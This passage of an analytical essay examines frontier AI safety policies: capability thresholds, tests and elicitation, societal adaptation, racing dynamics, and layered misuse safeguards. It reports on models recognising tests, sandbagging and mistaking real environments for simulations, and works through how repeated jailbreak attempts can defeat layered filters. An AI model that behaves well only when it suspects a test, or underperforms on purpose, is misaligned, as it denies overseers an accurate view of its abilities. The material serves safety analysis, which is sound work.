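Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is much more slowly than laboratories improve it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to draft a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender, the links and the number of recipients.

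Some of these bottlenecks don't apply to attackers, who don't wait for a regulator's approval, train a workforce or worry about lawsuits. But attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, particularly in biology. Karnofsky accepts that these physical limits matter, and says that strict enough controls on things such as DNA synthesis might make biological weapons infeasible to produce, even for someone with expert advice.

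Most of the physical bottlenecks come before the first harm. The authorities have a year to find a group that spends that long growing and testing a pathogen, but only if they are watching for suspicious purchases or behaviour. Once the group releases the pathogen, infected people spread it without equipment. The response time starts when the first people fall ill, so the year in the laboratory does not shorten it.

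Malicious software faces fewer physical limits at either stage. An attacker can test it on rented computers and send it around the world in minutes. Causing physical damage is harder because power stations and water systems use varied and often old equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. That variety makes a single worldwide collapse less likely, though a regional one could still kill many people.

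Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to expect fewer catastrophes than one might predict from a model's test scores, but less reason to expect that a catastrophe would be slow once it had begun.

### Learning from the first event

People have made most technologies safer by trial and error. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), explains why this method fails for an existential risk, which he defines as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Either nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, or the survivors would be unable to use the lesson. People would have to foresee such a disaster and pay to prevent it without having seen one.

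Bostrom's reasoning does not automatically apply to the harms that frontier safety policies cover. He lists Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal, the First World War, influenza, smallpox and AIDS among the disasters that people have learned to manage through experience. Several of these killed far more people than OpenAI's severity threshold requires. Investigators could still study an attack that killed 5,000 people, and governments could change their laws in response. Premise 2 therefore needs another justification for catastrophes that most people would survive.

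One justification is the scale of the possible damage. Karnofsky cites estimates that Covid-19 caused between 7 and 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Lowering the chance of another such pandemic by one in a thousand would therefore be worth about $13.8 billion in output alone, which could justify a great deal of testing and some delay. But delaying a model could also delay treatments it might help researchers find. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a particular risk outweighs the benefits that come with it.

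Another argument for prevention is that it may be impossible to learn from a catastrophe afterwards. Aviation is the usual example of learning from disaster. A crash kills a few hundred people at most, investigators recover the wreckage, and airlines can correct the fault in other aircraft before it causes another crash. A pandemic might offer none of these advantages. More than six years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where it came from. If investigators could not tell whether a new disease had been released deliberately, they would be unlikely to establish whether a particular AI model had helped.

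Even a clear lesson may be hard to apply. If the attacker used copied weights or a published method, other people could use them again. Bostrom thinks one attack would also give more people the idea, so there might be more imitators while governments were still working out what had happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how governments would have to survive an AI emergency and then make lasting changes, when political pressure might favour a quick local fix.

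The case for prevention before release is overwhelming for a disaster that ends civilisation, and strong for a pandemic that kills millions and has an uncertain origin. For an attack that kills a hundred people and leaves good evidence, the case depends much more on what prevention costs.

### Preparing society for the first event

Waiting and preventing are not the only choices. A government could expect some models to be misused and spend the time beforehand making the damage smaller. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out how this might work. They describe harm as a chain that starts with the development of a capability and continues through its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Developers' safeguards act at the beginning of the chain. Adaptation covers the rest, in three ways:

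- avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or more costly;
- defence reduces the initial harm if someone tries anyway;
- remedy limits what follows from that harm.

Protecting potential targets does not limit what legitimate users can do with a model. Backup power, for example, makes a hospital safer whoever attacks the grid and whichever model they use. If a developer blocks questions about viruses, it may stop a terrorist, but it may also obstruct a student or a vaccine researcher.

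Bernardi and colleagues consider a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure. They suggest international agreements and better detection of intruders to avoid such an attack. Defences include using AI to find and repair security holes, and networks through which organisations share information about attacks. The remedies they suggest are backup systems and drills for restarting the power grid.

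These measures affect response time differently. Nobody could have organised a defence against the Slammer worm in the few minutes it took to spread, but Microsoft had published a fix for the security hole six months earlier. If administrators had applied it to half of the vulnerable machines, the worm would have found new victims half as often, and the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. People still could not have intervened in time, but half as many machines would have been at risk. Against the fastest attacks, defenders have to patch their machines and divide their networks beforehand, or let software respond automatically.

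Preparation helps more with recovery. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored the supply within about six hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which was possible because the equipment still had manual controls. An operator that had automated everything and dismissed the staff who could work without computers might have taken much longer. Most cyberattacks would no longer be irremediable, in OpenAI's sense, if operators had working backups and had practised using them. The exceptions are attacks that destroy equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers, and attacks that cause deaths before power or medical care returns.

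Bernardi and colleagues use three headings that fit a pandemic, though they do not work through that example. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for. Ventilation, masks and early detection can slow an outbreak, and vaccines and treatments can end it.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, compared with 326 days for Covid-19. In the earlier example of an outbreak growing from 10 cases to a million, a 100-day response would be in time if cases doubled about every six days, but too late if they doubled every three.

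Slowing the spread would make up the difference. If masks and ventilation stretched the doubling period from three days to nine, the outbreak would take about 150 days to reach a million cases. A vaccine after 326 days would still come too late, but one after 100 days would arrive with some time to spare. Together, the faster vaccine and the slower spread could turn a sudden catastrophe into a serious outbreak that governments can contain, though neither is enough alone. After a vaccine is approved, countries still have to make and distribute enough doses to protect people.

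Zhang and colleagues describe four phases in China's emergency planning: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and finally rebuilding and learning from what happened. They place frontier safety policies in the first two phases. By preparedness they mainly mean prevention, which they compare to building codes that make fires less likely, as opposed to fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that developers suspend access to dangerous models and that companies renting out computing power cut off AI systems that are copying themselves.

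How much incident reporting helps depends on how quickly the harm spreads. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If cases of a disease double every three days, they grow by only about a quarter in 24 hours, so the report could be very useful. A fast computer worm would finish spreading long before either deadline.

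The main weakness of this approach is that much of the preparation hasn't been done yet. Bernardi and colleagues note that Britain took decades to reduce smoking after people understood the danger, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They say this would matter most where even a temporary failure could cause irreversible damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes among its open research questions which emergency plans would suit AI projects and the US government. Researchers are also still working out how to measure a society's readiness, which is the purpose of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

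Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, which seems right. Adaptation is already a reasonable substitute for some controls on cyber capabilities, at least where the people who run important systems have prepared. For pandemics, it is not yet a substitute, though it could become one. Until then, holding back a dangerous capability protects people while vaccines and air filters can't.

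### If someone else will release it anyway

While only one developer has a dangerous model, withholding it from the public keeps nearly everyone from using it. But other companies may soon build models with the same capability. If they release them without safeguards, terrorists will use those models, and the cautious developer will have lost customers without preventing an attack.

Bostrom takes this objection further than most critics of AI policy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that when a technology puts mass destruction within reach of individuals, extra caution by one actor would do "basically nothing". His own general solution, which is much more drastic than testing models before release, would require governments to watch their populations closely enough to stop almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. He acknowledges the dangers of this idea but mostly leaves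 them aside.

Falling costs support the objection. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Many developers may likewise come to match today's most capable model, and the decision of the company that built it first will then matter much less.

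The objection holds completely only under fairly strict conditions. Another developer must soon offer a version of the capability that is about as useful for causing harm, no better protected, and available to dangerous users. The first developer's caution must have no influence on what the other does, and nobody can have used the interval to prepare. If all of this is true, the first release adds very little risk.

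If the other release comes later, the delay has value even if it prevents nothing in the long run. If unrestricted access to a capability carries a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, holding it back for nine months avoids a risk of about 7.5%. Bostrom also allows that a short delay can help because protective technologies may arrive in the meantime. How much defenders gain depends on how long the capability stays scarce and what they do during that time.

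The benefit of one developer's restraint also depends on how easy the attack is. In the earlier example, 100 dangerous people had access to a model and the world could expect one catastrophe every ten years, or a chance of about 9.5% in any one year. If one developer's restraint cut the number with access to 50, the chance would fall to about 4.9%. But if attacks were so easy that the world could expect ten catastrophes a year, at least one in a given year would still be almost certain after halving access.

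Bostrom makes a similar point about motives. He thinks halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving reduces the number of such people by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, a reduction that small would prevent devastation only 5–10% of the time.

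One developer's restraint is most useful while the dangerous capability is rare and hard to use. Restraint is also hardest to justify to investors at that stage, because there has been no disaster and the model may have no serious competitor.

Appealing to what others will do can also be self-fulfilling. If several developers each release a model because they expect the others to, they all release, although all of them might have preferred to wait. Bostrom gives an example from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

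Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a working bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued even after Germany's defeat. A rival can be a good reason to take a risk, but the people taking it need to find out what the rival is doing and reconsider if that changes. The same is true of a company that says its competitors are about to release an equally dangerous model. Karnofsky would let voluntary commitments lapse if a developer that did not follow them came close to building a more capable model. Invoking such a clause is reasonable only if the company has evidence that this is happening.

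Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run. He thinks that as more companies become able to build dangerous models, governments will need regulation, and probably international agreements. Premise 3 is therefore true only for a limited time if it applies to a single developer, but it could stay true for much longer if it applied to a decision that all capable developers had to make under the same rules.

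### Three claims still to be tested

Even if all of this is right, a developer has to know which of its models are dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. To avoid the black balls, people would need some clue to a ball's colour before drawing it, such as a texture that tended to go with that colour. Capability tests are meant to supply such clues, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably. Karnofsky says it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability.

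Experts can make serious mistakes even when they know what they are looking for. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

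The fifth premise, that safeguards can reduce the danger enough, is also uncertain. Safeguards have to keep working against people who are trying to defeat them and sharing their methods. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that users could get around the restrictions on existing models for nearly any task, and that there was no guarantee anyone would solve this within a particular time. Models and safeguards have both changed since, so his observation can't establish how well today's safeguards work.

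The last premise is that developers will keep their promises. A company may understand the danger and have an effective safeguard available, yet still release too early because it would lose customers or its lead by waiting. It may also interpret an ambiguous test in its own favor. The argument for prevention gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it doesn't show that they will.

### Which harms the argument fits

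The argument is strongest when a model could help someone cause an outbreak of a pathogen that spreads easily, especially before symptoms appear. The outbreak could grow faster than vaccines arrive, smaller failures might not give any warning beforehand, and most countries have not built the defences that would change this. The argument is also stronger while few developers have models that can give this help, because each developer's decisions then affect a large share of the people who could use it.

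The case for preventing cyberattacks before release is strong when a model can find and exploit unknown security holes in many well-defended systems by itself, particularly if the attack could destroy equipment that takes months to replace. The case is weaker for break-ins that victims can detect and repair. Criminals attempt those constantly, so developers and investigators get many chances to learn, and better security also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

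The argument is weakest for fraud, slow manipulation and other harms made up of many small incidents. Karnofsky says that advance commitments may not suit such risks, and that noticing and reacting to them may work better. The argument is also weak, even for a very fast harm, if another model already offers the same help without safeguards.

When the argument holds, it usually supports putting conditions on a release or delaying it. It might be acceptable to give vetted researchers access to a dangerous biological capability today, and to give far more people access once countries can detect and contain an outbreak. Releasing a model's weights is the exception, because the developer cannot undo it.

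## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

To identify and hold back a dangerous model, a developer needs a written description of the ability it fears and a test for that ability. The test can miss an ability that the model has, or it can give a high score to a model that would be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

### From a threat model to a threshold

Developers usually begin by asking where attackers get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed cyberattack scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Companies then look for bottlenecks that a model could remove. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a similar method for setting its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm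 and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Developers then write tests for the important steps. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each one. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

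All of this depends on choosing the right bottleneck. A model that supplies expertise is dangerous if that is what attackers mainly lack, but it adds less risk than its scores suggest if they mainly lack materials. The developer may also overlook a route. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that there were ways to such weapons that it had not concentrated on. It thought these were less likely, but said it was unsure of that judgement.

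### How the wording differs

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Google DeepMind's entries follow version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025.

| Threshold | Who would use the model | What it would let them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology) | A novice with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
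| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology) | An expert, or nobody if the model works through tools | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model complete the whole process of making a threat |
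| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few specialists it would otherwise need |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Not specified | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security holes |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Exploit unknown holes in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish |
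| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale through high-impact attacks |

None of these thresholds gives a probability of success. OpenAI's threshold requires a model to give "meaningful" help and Anthropic's requires it to help "significantly", so two careful people could study the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. Karnofsky's proposal specifies $50,000, six months and a 10% chance of success, so they would at least agree on what they were trying to estimate.

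Some differences between the thresholds would matter in practice. OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating a weapon, while CB-1 also covers deploying it. A model that helped a novice with the laboratory work but not with using the weapon could reach High without reaching CB-1. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. To estimate it, the company has to judge how many people would attempt an attack, which it cannot learn by testing a model.

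In May 2026, Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold to require greater ability from a model but less potential damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's earlier safety documents, gives the previous wording. It covered models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there might be hundreds in the world, and the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19.

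Anthropic's change to its threshold has already affected a decision. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat that worries it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the wording covers only one path to harm. The objection seems sound, because a model could save a weapons programme years of work without replacing any of its scientists.

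The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High cybersecurity threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. For example, a model might let one skilled hacker do the work of twenty, even though she is still needed at every step. OpenAI's text covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, so the company could classify this model as High but would not have to.

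The cyber thresholds are easier to test than the biology thresholds. They mostly describe what a model can do by itself, so a developer can put the model in a closed network and see whether it breaks into the systems there. The biology thresholds mostly describe what a person can do with a model's help, which a developer can measure properly only by recruiting people, giving some of them the model and watching them work.

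### From test to decision

OpenAI calls its automated tests scalable evaluations. For each one, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached High or Critical capability. It seeks further evidence from red-teamers and outside evaluators in what it calls deep dives, which can also include laboratory studies.

Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can also find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action.

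That last option is the weak point of the procedure, because a low score on an automated test can end the inquiry before any expert has tried the model. A badly chosen test or an indicative threshold set too high may therefore go unnoticed. Setting the thresholds in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but the group could still discount a high score because it bases its decision on all the evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves.

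Under its policy, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its staff use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. If a model did not reach the High threshold, smaller versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

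In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It explained that tests fixed in advance might miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It committed instead to making a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models it tested and a dangerous level, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

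Anthropic can now drop an outdated test without changing its policy. But it can choose which evidence to emphasise after seeing the results, which is harder for a company that has committed to a specific test and score.

### Why a low score proves little

A model's failure to solve a difficult problem in a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be, because the testers may, for example, have written poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model too soon. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 20 times, and can recognise success, has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

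OpenAI tries to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model. It tests with the most capable settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it intends to publish the weights, it should also train the model further on dangerous tasks, since anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could get, because somebody may find a better method after release.

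The test score is a lower bound on what the model can do under good conditions, but not on how much it would help a particular person. A model may answer an expert's written questions correctly and still fail to help a beginner who cannot describe what has gone wrong.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Neither low nor high test scores are conclusive, so a developer sometimes cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards intended for models that could help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in all its earlier models. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability.

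OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate software for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that OpenAI had warned of this level of risk in June.

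Both companies were following the same rule. If the evidence could not rule out a dangerous ability, they applied the safeguards as if the model had it. Under this rule, an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards, whereas a company that waited for proof of the ability would release the model without them. The rule also saves time, because the best experiments take months.

The rule's safeguards hinder some legitimate users, and they benefit no one if the model was harmless.

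Another drawback is that the threshold stops distinguishing between models. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. That is sensible preparation, but once every model receives High safeguards, it matters little in practice whether a particular model has reached High, and the company has less reason to pay for an expensive study to find out.

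Uncertainty also has much greater consequences for the developer at the next level. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical, the company should halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was still willing to apply the rule to Astra. But a company that stands to lose months of development has a strong incentive to decide it can rule out the danger.

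gentic.news points to a further problem, which is that outsiders cannot tell whether companies make these decisions by consistent criteria. It discusses intermediate warning levels that would require evidence of safety before a developer could stop adding protection. Google DeepMind has moved some way in this direction. It applies some mitigations before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and in April 2026 it introduced a new set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

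### A trial in a real laboratory

The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent relied mainly on on-screen tests of the models. At about the same time, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested what beginners could do with such models in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

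The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days earlier. They also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

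Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI assistance made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

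The trial's failure to find a difference in the main outcome is weak evidence that none existed. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

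The trial is still the best reason in this evidence to distrust written tests as a measure of practical danger. The models had beaten experts on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Beginners may not have known enough to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. In Anthropic's own trial before the release of Opus 4, people using the model to write plans for acquiring a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but a high score for a written plan doesn't show that the person could carry it out.

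Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning skill that people are supposed to learn only by doing or by watching others. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Part of the Boston trial supports their argument. More than half the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

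The trial's average and upper limit don't apply directly to an attacker. The participants had at most 156 hours each, while someone working full-time for the six months in Karnofsky's threshold would have about 1,000. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention.

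The trial also cannot show how much a model would help someone who already has the skills. An expert might benefit more, because he can recognise a bad answer and use a good one immediately, but he may also need less help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and believed it described state-sponsored weapons developers. Such developers would already have the basic laboratory skills that the trial's volunteers were still learning.

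The trial is a starting point for judging the models of 2026. Participants received some poor help because the models made mistakes in analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they may help less when a person needs to watch a technique being done. Another trial with current models could separate these effects, but it would take time. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. The notes in *CB Threat Models* suggest that by then Anthropic was close to releasing a model that it thought had probably crossed CB-1.

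### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. They can do it badly for ordinary reasons, such as a limited budget. In one automated biology test of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units in which models process text. That much use would cost a customer roughly $50, and a well-funded weapons programme would spend more.

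Anthropic says it tries to match the effort it would expect from an attacker, and OpenAI tests unrestricted versions of its models for the same purpose. These measures work reasonably well for methods that testers already know. Testers can also increase the budget in stages and track the score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not found the model's limit.

Testing before release cannot account for tools that do not exist yet. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems that appeared after their trial make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. When such tools arrive, a developer can retest its model and tighten the safeguards on its own service, but it cannot do the same for safeguards on weights it has already published.

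### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Tests of behaviour are meant to show what the model would do in real use, so their results are misleading if it behaves well only when it detects a test. In tests of ability, detection is a problem only if it leads the model to perform worse than it could. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

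There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns they associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, although suppressing these patterns can also affect the model in other ways.

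A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office quotes the company's account of an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A model trained and tested in many artificial environments may come to treat a real one as another exercise, and good behaviour in tests would not reveal this.

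Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. That helps, but convincing tests are expensive to build, and connecting a model to real systems can create the danger that the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a way to elicit the ability despite it or by assuming a conservative upper limit on what the model could do if it tried. To set that limit, the company needs other evidence, such as the results of further training or the abilities of similar models. Anthropic accepts in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so it does not guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage.

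Sandbagging is probably a smaller problem for today's weapons thresholds than poor elicitation, because nobody has shown a frontier model hiding a major biological ability from its developer. But such hiding would leave little evidence, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer measure improvement. If two models answer 98% of the questions correctly, the test provides almost no information about which is more dangerous. Scores can climb quickly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, which left too little room on the scale to measure another gain of that size.

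Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on an internal model that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

A saturated test, which every model passes, still shows that a model is good at the test, but it cannot show that the model lacks a harder skill. This is a problem when a developer wants to show that a model has not reached the next threshold. Developers do write harder tests, but writing them and checking the answers takes time, and the next model may pass those too.

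Developers can instead rely more on human judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 largely because a small group of experts found weaknesses in its strategic judgement and technical guidance. Experts can notice faults that an automated test would miss, but they are few, work slowly and may disagree. Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff about how well a model can do AI research. People who use a model every day know it well, but they may misjudge dangers they have not seen. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that used this survey, found that the answers provided little evidence about the risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

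### How small errors add up

Even a good testing system becomes less reassuring when companies use it many times. Suppose that one new model in ten crosses a threshold for the first time, and that the tests miss one in ten of those. The chance of a missed crossing is then 1% for each release. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss over n releases is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For ten releases this is about 10%. If five developers each release ten models in a year, it is about 39%.

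Keeping the chance of any miss across those 50 releases below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per release. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate from experience, because a developer would need about 3,000 independent releases without a miss to claim it with 95% confidence.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar tests that may miss the same capabilities. In the extreme case, the tests have a 10% chance of failing for all 50 models and otherwise work for all of them. The chance of any miss would then be about 10% instead of 39%, but a failure would hide all of that year's crossings, about five. In both cases, the expected number of missed models is one every two years.

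A missed threshold crossing does not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, because someone would still have to find the capability and use it without being stopped by another safeguard. If a developer already applies its safeguards for High to every new model, failing to notice that one has reached High makes no difference. The danger then comes from missing the next threshold up, where the extra safeguards are not yet in place, and from companies that add safeguards only after a test shows they are needed.

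## How developers judge that safeguards are sufficient

Safeguards can make up for a missed capability threshold only if they work against people who want to defeat them, can try many times and share what they find. Even a low failure rate may be too high when a single successful attempt could cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop.

### The layers against misuse

The first safeguard is training the model to recognise and refuse requests for help with, say, growing a pathogen. Refusals cost very little to run and stop most people who simply ask, but users have repeatedly found wordings that still get an answer.

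Classifiers perform only one task, so a developer can retrain them against a new jailbreak without changing the main model. A blocking classifier has to stop an answer before the user reads the useful part, because the developer cannot withdraw the information afterwards.

Developers monitor whole accounts and groups of accounts, because a question about laboratory equipment that looks harmless alone may be alarming alongside twenty others. This monitoring leads to bans. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to automate account investigations almost completely by January 2027, starting with suspected cyberattacks on some of its products.

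With vetted access, the developer checks who someone is and then lets them ask questions that it blocks for everyone else. This allows a virologist to do her work, but the checks can't show what she will do in the future. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and he would have passed almost any check of this kind.

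OpenAI bases several claims on these measures, which it might try to establish before a release. One is that malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model. Another is that if the model helps them, monitors will stop or catch them before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". A third is that the people with access will not use it to cause severe harm. Any one of these claims would be enough if it were completely true, but developers combine several imperfect measures and hope that one catches what another misses.

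### What the layers add up to

Suppose a request has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets through all three. The chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 1,000 requests, this is 63%. A lone attacker could send that many in a few weeks, or in an hour with a script.

Bans help a great deal, at least at first. Suppose each failed request leads to a ban with probability b = 20%, and each request succeeds with probability p = 0.1%. The chance that an account succeeds before it is closed is

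p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

which is about 0.5%. The average account makes only about five requests.

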